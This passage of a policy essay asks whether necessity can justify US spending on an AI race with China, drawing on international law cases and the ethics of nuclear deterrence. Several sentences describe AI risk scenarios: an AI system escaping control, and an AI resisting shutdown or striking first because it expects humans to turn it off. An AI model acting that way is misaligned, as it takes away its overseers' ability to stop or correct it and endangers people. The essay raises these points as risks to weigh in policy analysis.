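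The court accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment but rejected its plea of necessity. In 1989 the dangers were still uncertain, and Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the river water. The court did allow that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to happen, but a mere possibility isn't enough. A decisive Chinese advantage in AI is at present only a possibility, so it doesn't meet that standard.

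The court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the peril had been real, because it had helped create the situation. Hungary had signed the treaty, asked in 1983 to slow the work down, and agreed in February 1989 to speed it up again, three months before stopping it.

The Argentine cases show how much depends on the way a tribunal applies this condition. In the 1990s Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar and promised foreign investors in its gas industry tariffs calculated in dollars. The economy collapsed at the end of 2001. In January 2002 the government abandoned both policies, and the peso soon lost most of its value. Two American companies with shares in Argentine gas firms, CMS and LG&E, brought separate claims under the same investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity against both.

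The CMS tribunal rejected the plea in 2005 and ordered Argentina to pay $133.2 million. It thought the crisis was severe but fell short of total collapse, that the government had other options, and that years of government policy had contributed significantly to the emergency. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal accepted the plea as covering about 17 months. It relied mainly on a security clause in the treaty and used Article 25 as support. It required the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and found that they had not. Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals and had been a judge in the Hungarian case.

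A committee that reviewed the CMS award in 2007 criticised its reasoning on necessity but had no power to overturn it on that ground, so the LG&E decision may be the better one. Still, the state should probably bear the burden of proof when the issue is whether to impose a new risk. The investors were trying to reconstruct the causes of a crisis under a foreign government. An administration that asks for money for an AI race knows more than its critics do about what it has said to Beijing and how its intelligence agencies judge the effects.

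### The camper and the firebreak

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, has a similar rule for individuals. It gives a defence to someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Under Section 3.02(2), a person who recklessly or negligently brought about the situation cannot use this defence against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict. The *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes follows this wording, but the Code has had less effect on legislation than on scholarship. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* finds that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence.

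Robinson (1985) tests rules of this kind in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* with the case of a camper whose defective muffler starts a forest fire. The camper then burns a field as a firebreak. Some US states would deny him the necessity defence simply because he caused the fire, even if he could not have known about the muffler. Under the Model Penal Code, the defence depends on whether he was at fault, but the Code is unclear about what the fault must relate to. He might have been careless about the muffler without having any reason to expect a fire that would threaten a town. The Code also mentions only recklessness and negligence, so an arsonist who started the fire on purpose seems to keep the defence.

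Robinson would judge starting the fire and burning the field separately. Burning the field is justified if it saves a town, whoever started the fire. If the law denied this defence to the camper because he started the fire, he would have a reason to walk away, and the owner of the field could lawfully stop him from saving the town. A stranger who helped him burn the field would also be justified even though the camper was not. But starting the fire may still be an offence, and the punishment for it should depend on what the camper intended or foresaw when he started it.

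Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, says that most theorists favour an approach like Robinson's, while the law usually bars the defence. Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical problem, since a person can be culpable at one moment and blameless at a later one. He thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to handling this correctly.

Robinson's argument about the field is persuasive and helps supporters of AI spending. If China is about to gain a decisive advantage, the United States should be able to protect itself even if an earlier administration provoked the Chinese effort. Historians and voters can judge that administration separately.

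But the comparison with the camper has a limit, because his firebreak does not start another forest fire, while race spending might help create another emergency. Each year's budget responds to what China has already done and also gives China a reason to do more. Congress therefore has to judge each appropriation both as a response to the current emergency and as a possible cause of the next one.

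### What the United States has contributed

In a security dilemma, one state's measures for its own safety make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. According to *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, this is more likely when attack seems easier than defence, so that each side fears being too slow, and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

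The paper argues that weapons using AI tend to meet both conditions. Their abilities depend on software that outsiders cannot see, and the software changes so quickly that an accurate assessment may soon be out of date. States also have little shared experience of these weapons to guide negotiations on limits. And a weapon that acts at machine speed may seem to leave a slower opponent no time to respond. Much of this applies even more to a large data centre, whose purpose is hard to judge from outside.

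Because a rival cannot see what a state is building, it has to rely more on what the state says. The paper therefore advises governments not to claim that their systems will bring an unprecedented decisive advantage and not to speak publicly of an AI arms race. American officials have spoken of such a race and come close to claiming such an advantage. Trump has promised dominance for decades, and Rendall and colleagues report that he also proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

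A government that repeats a company's claims without checking them is responsible for the result, even though the company's own lobbying for an AI race is not automatically state conduct.

Some evidence suggests that China reacts to American technology and policy. In 1986 four senior Chinese scientists, alarmed by Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, persuaded Deng Xiaoping to start a large state research programme in advanced technology. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, beat the world's best players of Go, a board game that originated in China. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

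Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes a more recent exchange in which the Chinese and US governments each became alarmed by the other country's progress in AI. ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials fear that they were losing ground to the United States and that the technology might threaten the ruling party's control over ideas. They responded by regulating such systems and advancing China's own. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States and intensified the race.

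A sequence of events does not prove that each one caused the next. For example, after the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, China set up a state chip fund of about $47 billion, slightly larger than its previous two funds combined. But the earlier funds date from 2014 and 2019, so China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the restrictions.

The American contribution to China's abilities is easier to establish. American researchers published many of the ideas behind modern AI, American companies sold China the chips, and Chinese developers have learned from the outputs of American models. Most of this was blameless, and Robinson rightly objects to rules that penalise people for blameless contributions. Talk of lasting dominance is different because anyone could foresee that it might encourage a rival to race, and it wasn't needed to build anything.

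### China's motives, the present danger and new officials

Supporters of the spending can correctly reply that China has its own reasons to develop AI, including economic growth, military strength and control of its population. American restraint would not have kept China out of the field. But the danger that could justify race spending is more specific, namely that China will try to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate others. Beijing does not clearly have that aim yet, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to race if the narrative that a race is under way takes hold.

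A second reply is that past mistakes do not remove a present danger. Britain signed a naval agreement with Hitler in 1935 that allowed Germany to rebuild its fleet, and in 1938 it helped to hand him Czechoslovakia's border defences. Nobody thinks that the British had lost the right to defend themselves in 1940. Germany would have ruled millions of people who had no part in those decisions, and some who had opposed them.

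This reply is correct about past contributions. Nothing Britain could say in 1940 would have undone the Munich agreement. But a state that is still contributing to the danger can also reduce it by stopping. The American government could drop its promises of dominance tomorrow without giving up any computing power. An official who has not tried this cannot claim to have run out of safer means.

A continuing contribution also reduces the benefit of the spending. In the earlier example, China had a 5 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and the spending removed one-fifth of it, or one percentage point. Suppose the spending also leads China to try harder, which by itself would raise the chance to 5.5 per cent. Removing one-fifth of that leaves 4.4 per cent, so the benefit is only 0.6 of a percentage point. If China's response would raise the chance to 6.25 per cent, the benefit disappears,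 but the added risk of losing control remains.

A strong American effort might instead ease the race by convincing Chinese leaders that they cannot win and should concentrate on making useful products. Deterrence sometimes works this way, so supporters of the spending could fairly raise the possibility. But a state that expects to lose a decisive race also has a reason to sabotage the leader or take more risks, so discouragement is not clearly the most likely result.

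The third reply is that today's officials may not be to blame. Clayton took charge of the Super Intelligence Force only in October 2026, and a new Congress will sit in January. This carries little weight in international law, which treats a state as the same party even when its government changes. The CMS tribunal said that no single administration had caused Argentina's crisis and traced its roots to the 1980s, but it still counted the crisis against Argentina.

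That approach is fair for deciding what a country owes to others, but less fair for deciding how much to blame a particular person. A newly elected member of Congress who votes for the spending has not forfeited anything because of Trump's rhetoric. She is responsible for the foreseeable effects of her own vote, including how China will interpret it, and she is better placed than her predecessors to signal a change of policy.

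### When both sides plead necessity

If American spending justifies a Chinese response and the Chinese response justifies more American spending, both governments can plead necessity at every step while the danger to both grows. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who is also armed. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would like him to. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

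By the evidence-relative standard, both men might be justified in shooting, in the sense that each has good reason to be afraid. This shows why they should consider other options besides shooting and doing nothing. If either man has time to speak, he ought to speak, and governments have much more time to do so than the two men have.

A simplified version of a model by the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson shows how mutual fear can inflate spending. Suppose each of two governments spends *g* for its own reasons, plus a fraction *k* of whatever its rival spends. Each ends up spending *g*/(1 − *k*), so neither gains a lead. If *g* is $100 billion and each adds 50 cents for every dollar the other spends, each spends $200 billion, half of it in response to the other. If each adds 90 cents, each spends $1 trillion. If they match each other dollar for dollar, spending grows without limit.

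Article 25 avoids the problem by barring a state from pleading an emergency to which it contributed substantially. If both states contributed substantially, both pleas fail. The Hungarian case had a similar outcome. Czechoslovakia had responded to Hungary's withdrawal by diverting much of the Danube through its own territory, and the court found that this was unlawful too. Neither breach excused the other, and the treaty remained in force. If this approach were applied to AI, both countries could still protect their networks and guard their laboratories, and would lose only the right to endanger everyone else on the grounds that the other acted first.

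American officials may object that this treats two very different countries alike. In just war theory, the two sides of a war usually do not have equal claims. A bank robber cannot plead self-defence when a guard draws a gun, because the robber wrongfully caused the confrontation. If China prepared to invade Taiwan and the United States prepared to help defend it, their preparations would be morally different, even if each country frightened the other.

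But a just cause justifies only what it requires, and defending Taiwan does not require permanent superiority over China. Having a just cause also does not change China's reaction, because Chinese leaders do not accept that the American cause is just. Even a state in the right must consider its rival's likely response when judging whether an act is necessary and proportionate.

The difference between democracy and autocracy is harder to dismiss. American voters can remove their leaders, courts can overrule them, and newspapers can expose them. If one of the two countries had to hold overwhelming power, most people who value political freedom would have good reason to prefer the United States. Supporters can add that outsiders can check a democracy's promises of restraint more easily, because so much of its government is public.

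This is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but not yet a reason to prefer a race to mutual restraint, in which neither side would gain overwhelming power. Democratic institutions also do much less to reduce the risk that the race itself creates. An AI system that its makers cannot control would be no safer under an elected government, though a free press might help to expose the failure earlier. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, so they have little protection if an American government uses its advantage against them.

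Some measures avoid this problem because they make both countries safer even if both adopt them. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American official could hope that the Soviet Union would copy that precaution, but few would hope that China will copy a race to superintelligence.

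### "If we don't, they will"

Clayton's argument that other countries will continue regardless is a version of a very common excuse. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his cases is a scientist who considers taking a job developing chemical and biological weapons and reasons that if he refuses, somebody else will accept.

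Glover grants that if a replacement would do the same work just as well, the scientist's refusal might achieve nothing except to keep his own conscience clear. But Glover argues that indirect effects count too. One person's refusal can make it easier for others to refuse, and his acceptance can make the work seem respectable.

The argument works best when there is one job that somebody will fill, but an American superintelligence would not take the place of a Chinese one. China may build its own anyway, perhaps sooner because of the American example, and the world would then face the risks of two projects. The comparison with the scientist fits only if the first country to succeed can stop all the others, which depends on the uncertain claim about decisive advantage.

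The argument that China will build the system if America does not also depends on how much later the Chinese system would arrive. A ten-year delay would leave time for safety research and negotiation, so the Chinese system would not really replace the American one. The argument is much stronger if the delay is six months. But an American slowdown would probably delay the Chinese system as well, since China learns from American models.

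Glover uses another example to discuss the idea that a contribution can be too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Later they begin to feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go just as hungry. Similarly, each AI budget may add too little risk to detect, while many together add a great deal. Supporters who call the AI Arsenal harmless because private spending is so much larger should count its small share of the danger, just as they count its small share of the benefit.

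Britain's decision to build HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship launched in 1906, shows how the argument can be both true and incomplete. The ship's speed and heavy guns made every earlier battleship obsolete, including those that had given Britain an enormous lead over Germany. Critics complained that the navy had thrown this lead away. The decision's defenders answered that somebody was going to build such a ship, and the United States and Japan were indeed already planning similar ones. By moving first, Britain also kept a clear advantage until 1914.

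But the fleet Britain feared most was Germany's, and Germany began its first dreadnought only in 1907. It might have done so without the British example, though perhaps later, since the larger ships required an expensive widening of the Kiel Canal. American officials who say that others will build superintelligence anyway would have a stronger case if they could show, as the British navy could, that someone else had already drawn up the plans.

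## Nuclear deterrence as a precedent for permanent emergency

The naval race that followed the *Dreadnought* ended in a world war, but the nuclear arms race settled into a standoff that has lasted more than seventy years. Walzer defended nuclear deterrence as a response to supreme emergency, although the nuclear powers were at peace with each other and the policy had no planned end. Deterrence is therefore the closest precedent for officials who want to invoke necessity to justify AI spending in peacetime, year after year.

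### Walzer's reluctant defence

In chapter 17 of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer considers an analogy from the theologian Paul Ramsey. Suppose a government ended road deaths by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Drivers would take great care, but the method would be monstrous because it would use innocent lives merely to restrain other people. Deterrence seems to use an enemy's civilians in the same way.

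Walzer replies that deterrence does nothing to its hostages. The babies would be terrified, whereas Russians and Americans led normal lives and seldom thought about the missiles. He argues that the wrong lies in the intention, and compares deterrence to a police force that threatens to kill every murderer's family and friends. Even if the threat worked so well that the police never killed anyone, they would have committed themselves to murder.

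Walzer nevertheless accepts deterrence for the time being. In an ordinary war, a side that obeys the rules while its enemy breaks them can usually make up the disadvantage in other ways. But a country without nuclear weapons has no defence against an enemy willing to use them, and a state acting alone can only threaten the same in return. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition," Walzer concludes. His argument requires only that giving in to nuclear blackmail would cost a nation its independence, even if the Soviet Union was not as evil as Nazi Germany. Primoratz thinks this broad threshold is too low.

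Ramsey tried to remove the immoral threat from deterrence by proposing that states aim only at military targets and rely on the enemy's fear of the civilian deaths that would follow anyway. Walzer answers that a strategist who depends on those deaths cannot call them a side effect. Ramsey also suggested that a state could appear ready to destroy cities without intending to. Walzer thinks it is more honest to admit that every version of the policy depends on threatening mass murder.

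Walzer insists that supreme emergency is "never a stable position" and permits deterrence only on the condition that states look for ways out, even at some risk to themselves. A government that cites him to justify deterrence therefore also takes on a duty to search for an alternative.

### Intending what it would be wrong to do

In the 1980s, philosophers argued about whether a threat can be right when carrying it out would be wrong. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), counts four possible positions on whether it is permissible to use nuclear weapons and to threaten to use them. Walzer holds that using them is wrong but threatening to is acceptable for now. The difficulty is that a threat works only if someone might carry it out, and nobody would have a good reason to. Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack would gain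 nothing by retaliating, and that retaliation would be a second wrong.

In his 1978 article "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence", Gregory Kavka describes a defender who can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people, although the retaliation would be wrong. Intending a wrong act is usually wrong because it makes the act more likely. Here the intention makes the attack that would prompt the retaliation less likely. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

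But a rational and good person may be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Kavka later illustrated why with a story about a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would be paid in the morning, before you were due to drink, so you would then have no reason to go through with it. If you know that now, you cannot sincerely intend to drink it. A good leader who knows that retaliation would be pointless slaughter is in the same position. Kavka's third paradox is that it might be right for such a leader to try to corrupt himself so that he would retaliate. Governments have done something similar by training missile crews to obey launch orders at once.

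John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, three Catholic philosophers, reject deterrence completely in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argue that people who have resolved to kill the innocent if a certain event occurs have already made a murderous choice, even if the event never occurs. Bluffing would not avoid this, because even if a president privately decided never to fire, the officers, planners and voters who make the threat credible support it in earnest, and their intentions count too. The three philosophers regarded the Soviet Union as a grave menace and accepted that it might dominate a disarmed West. They still thought that the Western powers had to give up the weapons, alone if necessary, without waiting for a treaty.

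Jeff McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against deterrence, but that the argument from wrongful intention is not one of them. He admits that rejecting it may seem to condone intending mass murder. But McMahan is right to look for the objection elsewhere. If only intention mattered, a policy that ran the same risk of killing millions by accident would be blameless, even though the people it endangered would have good reason to object.

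### Counting the deaths

In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), Douglas Lackey set intentions aside and compared the deaths each policy could be expected to cause. He argued that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. A disarmed country may be more likely to be attacked, but a one-sided attack would kill far fewer people than a nuclear exchange.

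To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose that deterrence carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills 400 million people, while disarmament carries a 10 per cent chance of a strike that kills 20 million. The expected deaths are 8 million under deterrence and 2 million under disarmament, even though disarmament makes an attack five times as likely. If the chance of war under deterrence were only 0.5 per cent, the expected deaths would be the same under both policies.

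Kavka replied that Lackey had underestimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack or dominate a disarmed America. He also doubted that anyone should rely on expected deaths when the probabilities are guesses. In such cases, if every policy might end in disaster, he proposed choosing the one that makes a disaster of any kind least likely, which on the figures above is deterrence.

Kavka's rule is reasonable when the possible disasters are about equally bad, but it is a poor guide when one is much worse, since it would require a government to accept a 9 per cent chance of extinction to avoid a 10 per cent chance of conquest. To use the rule, supporters of an AI race would first have to show that losing control of AI would be no worse than Chinese domination, and that racing reduces the risk of domination by more than it increases the risk of losing control.

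Each side in the nuclear debate also tended to dwell on one danger and play down the other. McMahan (1986) observed that opponents of the weapons described the effects of a nuclear war and said little about the Soviet threat, while supporters stressed the evils of communism and called nuclear war "survivable". People in the AI debate are tempted to do the same. A government has not really compared the dangers if it estimates the one from China in detail but mentions the one from its own laboratories in a single sentence.

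### Whether an emergency can last for decades

Hendrickson points out in *In Defense of Realism* that when Walzer wrote, deterrence seemed likely to continue indefinitely. A danger can be both urgent and lasting, so a "permanent emergency" is possible even though the phrase sounds contradictory. People who live below an unsafe dam are in danger every day, and for about the last thirty years of the Cold War a missile could have arrived within half an hour on any day. It is harder to explain how a rule can be suspended for that long and still be a rule.

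Courts have faced a similar question about governments that suspend civil rights. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights considered Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The court said that its case law had never required an emergency to be temporary, but that the length of an emergency could affect whether the response was proportionate. It accepted that Britain faced an emergency but found the detentions disproportionate. The UN Human Rights Committee is stricter and says measures suspending rights must be exceptional and temporary.

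The court's approach also makes sense for deterrence. The longer an emergency lasts, the more time a government has had to find a safer policy, and the better its explanation needs to be for not having one. Britain had a few months to consider its options in 1940, while the nuclear powers have had decades. When an AI programme comes up for funding every year, Congress can ask each time what the government has done about the alternatives.

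In 1983 the US Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence on the condition that there be progress toward disarmament. Their pastoral letter, which Sagan quotes in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, gave a "strictly conditional acceptance" of deterrence as a "transitional strategy". In 2017, with thousands of nuclear weapons still in service, Pope Francis condemned their possession as well as the threat to use them.

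The nuclear powers' record is mixed. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. But nine states now have the bomb, and the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Walker (2020) studies how deeply nuclear weapons have become embedded in the states that own them, and wants to stop officials from hiding behind "vague promises of eventual disarmament".

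Shue (2004), in *Liberalism*, objects that Walzer's advice to cope with a supposedly permanent emergency is incompatible with his advice to take risks to escape it. Shue favors escape and argues that attempts to reconcile nuclear weapons with liberal principles fail. Liberals believe that each person has individual rights, but deterrence threatens to burn children to influence a government they did not choose.

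A permanent emergency also spreads to other states. Walzer notes that any state with a nuclear-armed enemy can use the same argument to justify building its own bomb, and that each new standoff is justified, or not, in the same way as the first. In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass examines the reasons states have given since 1945 for acquiring nuclear weapons, including supreme emergency. He finds most of them badly flawed and proposes a much stricter standard based on just war principles.

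Nuclear deterrence has weakened the rule against killing civilians less than one might have expected. In 1977, governments agreed a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that strengthened protection for civilians. Britain and France later joined on the understanding that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. The nuclear exception therefore remained, but the rule grew stronger in conventional war, and the breakdown in the conditions for restraint that Waldron describes did not spread there.

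An exception for AI would be harder to limit. Nuclear weapons are a separate class of objects controlled by a few officials, whereas AI is entering almost every part of government and business. If the race justified setting aside safety rules for frontier systems, officials and companies could make the same argument about most of the software they use.

### How an AI race differs from deterrence

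The weapons Walzer wrote about already existed. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and if the United States had disarmed unilaterally, it would have been at the Soviets' mercy. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, and if the United States declined to race, it would still have its nuclear arsenal. If Fearon is right, that arsenal would protect it even from a much stronger China. Walzer's permission depends on an absolute disadvantage, so it does not cover a race that begins before anyone has one.

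Deterrence also threatens harm only if the other side attacks, while an AI race endangers people whatever China does, because an American system could escape control even if Beijing never tried to build one. This difference weakens the argument for AI spending, though less than it first seems to. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye points out that deterrence works only if there is some prospect of nuclear use, deliberate or accidental. Anyone living near a target therefore bears some risk from false alarms and accidents, even if neither government wants a war.

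Spending on frontier AI is easier to defend than nuclear deterrence as far as intentions are concerned, and its supporters can concentrate on the risk. Researchers who train a frontier model don't intend to kill anyone under any circumstances, so the objection from Finnis, Boyle and Grisez does not apply to them. AI also has many peaceful uses. Walzer says that owning a rifle threatens nobody in particular, because a rifle has legitimate uses, whereas the hydrogen bomb is useful only as a threat. In this respect a data centre is more like the rifle.

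Deterrence has a natural stopping point, beyond which more weapons add little. In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts working for Robert McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy only about one percentage point more. The United States and the Soviet Union both went on to build far more weapons than this, but the stopping point made arms control easier, because neither side needed to be ahead to be safe. An AI race has no comparable point, since each side's security depends on how far ahead or behind the other it is.

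The aims of the two policies also conflict. Nuclear deterrence leaves both countries able to retaliate, while a race for a decisive advantage is meant to take that ability away from the rival. The nuclear balance is therefore an odd precedent for a programme intended to overturn it. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is much closer to deterrence than racing is.

Nuclear missiles are not launched without an order, and this has probably saved many lives. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. An AI system that acts on its own may leave no time for such a judgment, and it might resist an attempt to stop it. Rendall and colleagues describe a second security dilemma, in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut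 it down. Each might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

This difference weakens the AI argument considerably, but it is shrinking because AI may also enter nuclear command. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as the "dead hand", and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. Walzer considered a computer that would fire a country's missiles after any attack, without a further human decision. He said the people who designed or ordered it would be responsible for the deaths because they had planned for them. The makers of a frontier AI that caused a catastrophe could not blame the machine either, but they would be guilty of recklessness rather than murder because they would not have planned the deaths.

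It is also easier to count missiles than to measure an AI's abilities. Under deterrence, a moderate miscount does little harm. If American analysts had believed the Soviet Union had 1,200 missiles when it had 1,400, American submarines could still have retaliated. In a close AI race, misjudging a rival's progress by a few months could mean being wrong about who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that two rivals might go to war because each believed it would win, or that one might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled its defences.

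Uncertainty about the gap also gives officials a reason to keep racing every year, and the race may become harder to escape over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better software will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers, which inspectors could not easily count. Walzer's duty to look for a way out is therefore more urgent for AI than it was for the bomb.

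### How states become locked in

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Matthew Rendall, 2026) explains why states have found it so hard to leave the nuclear standoff. The title refers to a failure to macrosecuritise, which means to treat something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures. Rendall summarises the study in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

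Part of his explanation is the Collingridge dilemma. People disagree about how dangerous a new technology is, and by the time they agree, society has organised itself around it and removing it is expensive. After 1945, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy or even a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

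Nuclear weapons also appear to make major wars rarer but far worse. The people alive today get most of the benefit and pass most of the expected harm on to other countries and later generations. Because the danger in any one year is low, each generation has a reason to leave the problem to the next. Rendall calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons". In surveys, many Americans and Russians said that a nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They thought it was far off and that they could do nothing about it.

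A constant 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war would accumulate to about 26 per cent over thirty years, 63 per cent over a century and 87 per cent over two centuries. Rendall concludes that nuclear weapons are not worth the risk once one counts every generation, because someone will eventually use them.

That conclusion assumes the annual risk does not keep falling. If the risk were 10 per cent in the first decade and halved in every decade after that, the total risk would never exceed 19 per cent, however long the weapons lasted. A government can therefore do much of what Walzer asks without abolishing its weapons, as long as it keeps making the standoff safer.

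Rendall's study also contains the best argument for treating AI more leniently than deterrence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which grow the longer a dangerous situation lasts, from transition risks, which end once a particular change is complete. Nuclear war is a state risk, while many people regard superintelligence as a transition risk. If they are right, taking a one-time 10 per cent risk on AI would be about as dangerous as living for ten and a half years with a 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war, and the AI risk would end after the transition.

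Rendall doubts that the emergency would end. Learning to control AI may be a long and untidy process, more like curing all diseases than curing polio, and a method that works on one system may fail on its successor. He borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's image of AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company or government that cares mainly about the next few years may always be tempted to climb one more rung.

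He says only that AI may follow the same path as the bomb, and one technology is weak evidence for a general rule. Some governments have also abandoned weapons programmes. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and the United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Unlike either programme, frontier AI already supports a large commercial industry, and every new data centre adds investors, workers and customers who would lose money if the race stopped.

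## What spending the defence can support, and on what terms

AI programmes become harder to stop as they grow, so before funding them, Congress should decide which ones the danger from China can justify, and on what conditions. The answer differs greatly among the five kinds of spending in the fiscal 2027 request. In this table, gravity and closeness refer to the danger each kind of spending would counter. "Met" in the last column means the spending would not make that danger worse.

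| Spending | Gravity | Closeness | Necessity | Proportionality | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race spending | Met if a decisive advantage is possible, but the evidence is speculative | Not met: China is about seven months behind | Not met: safer means remain untried | Not shown: it may add more risk than it removes | Not met: it gives China a reason to race |
| General computing infrastructure | Depends on its use | Partly met: building takes years | Doubtful: companies already build far more | Met for running existing models, but not shown for training new ones | Unclear: outsiders cannot see its purpose |
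| Military use of existing systems | Met for ordinary military threats | Met: rival forces are adopting AI now | Met where AI beats the alternatives | Met after thorough testing | Mostly met, though some weapons would alarm rivals |
| Defence against AI-enabled attack | Met: banks, hospitals and power are at stake | Met: attacks are already happening | Met: nothing else replaces it | Met: it endangers almost nobody | Met, except for offensive work |
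| Safety and verification research | Met: it addresses loss of control and war | Met: the tools take years to develop | Met: every policy needs it | Met: it is cheap and adds little risk | Met: it can reassure rivals |

A supporter of the race would change most of the top row. She would say the danger is already close enough, because a country that waits until its rival's AI starts improving itself has waited too long. She would call the spending necessary because chip controls leak and nobody can yet verify an agreement. She would add that private laboratories already create most of the risk, and that China has its own reasons to build AI.

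A critic would reject those changes and make others, arguing that the gravest danger is an AI nobody can control and that race spending increases that danger. The critic would also count much of the computing infrastructure, and many military contracts with frontier laboratories, as race spending.

The supporter and the critic disagree mainly about how abruptly AI could improve and how Beijing would respond to American restraint. Faster improvement would strengthen the supporter's case on closeness, but also the critic's case on proportionality. Evidence about Beijing is easier to get. If China stopped publishing its best models and pooled its chips in a secret state project, or refused a precise offer of mutual restraint, the supporter's answers on closeness and necessity would become more plausible.

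### Data centres and contracts that serve two purposes

Since the same chips can run finished models or train new ones, it matters how much training the AI Arsenal could support. If a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building, network and power supply, the $46.0 billion requested for the AI Arsenal would buy about 900,000 chips. If the Department of War used a tenth of them for a three-month training run, and each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would total nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Today's frontier models may need more, but a small share of a facility built for ordinary purposes could support a serious race programme.

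Congress could separate these uses when it provides the money. Frontier training usually needs tens of thousands of chips in constant, fast communication, whereas finished models run well on smaller, scattered groups. Congress could therefore fund field containers and most regional centres on ordinary grounds, while requiring the "strategic training core" to meet the tests for race spending. It could also limit how much of the shared pool any one training run may use. The separation would be imperfect because developers are learning to spread training over several sites.

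The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill requires a plan for private data centres on military bases. If the government provided the land and a company provided the chips, government support for the AI race could grow without appearing in the AI budget. The government ought to specify in the leases whether the company may train frontier models there.

Military contracts raise a similar problem, because a laboratory can spend what it earns from the Pentagon on its next model. The direct effect is probably small. If frontier laboratories received half of the $6.8 billion for fitting AI into military systems and spent it all on training, that would be $3.4 billion, around 1 per cent of what the largest technology companies spend each year on data centres and chips.

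How the government buys could matter more than how much it spends. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay". This rewards whichever laboratory releases first and leaves testers little time. A better rule would have agencies buy the least risky model that can do the job, which will often be one the public has used for months.

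### Just preparation for war

In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, the legal scholar Mitt Regan and the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argue that a state has duties to others while it prepares to defend itself. They accept that it may develop weapons that use AI in targeting, since other states are interested in them and it has to protect its people. But it must test these weapons rigorously and review their legality before deploying them. It must also develop them in ways that do not provoke a security dilemma, in which frightened rivals may rush to deploy untested weapons of their own.

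Testing is especially important because these systems are often brittle, meaning they fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, and operators may not notice. Regan and Davidovic want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life, and some tests to be repeated when the weapon moves to a new environment. They favour introducing its abilities gradually, as hospitals do with junior doctors. Testers should also check whether a person or a simpler machine could do each part of the job better, which is close to asking whether the AI is necessary.

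They suggest that states avoid alarming rivals by publishing their weapons-testing methods but not the designs, agreeing on definitions, and exchanging advice on shutting down a system that exceeds its limits. They concede that such advice might make an enemy's weapons work better. The reason to share it is stronger for frontier AI, because a Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too.

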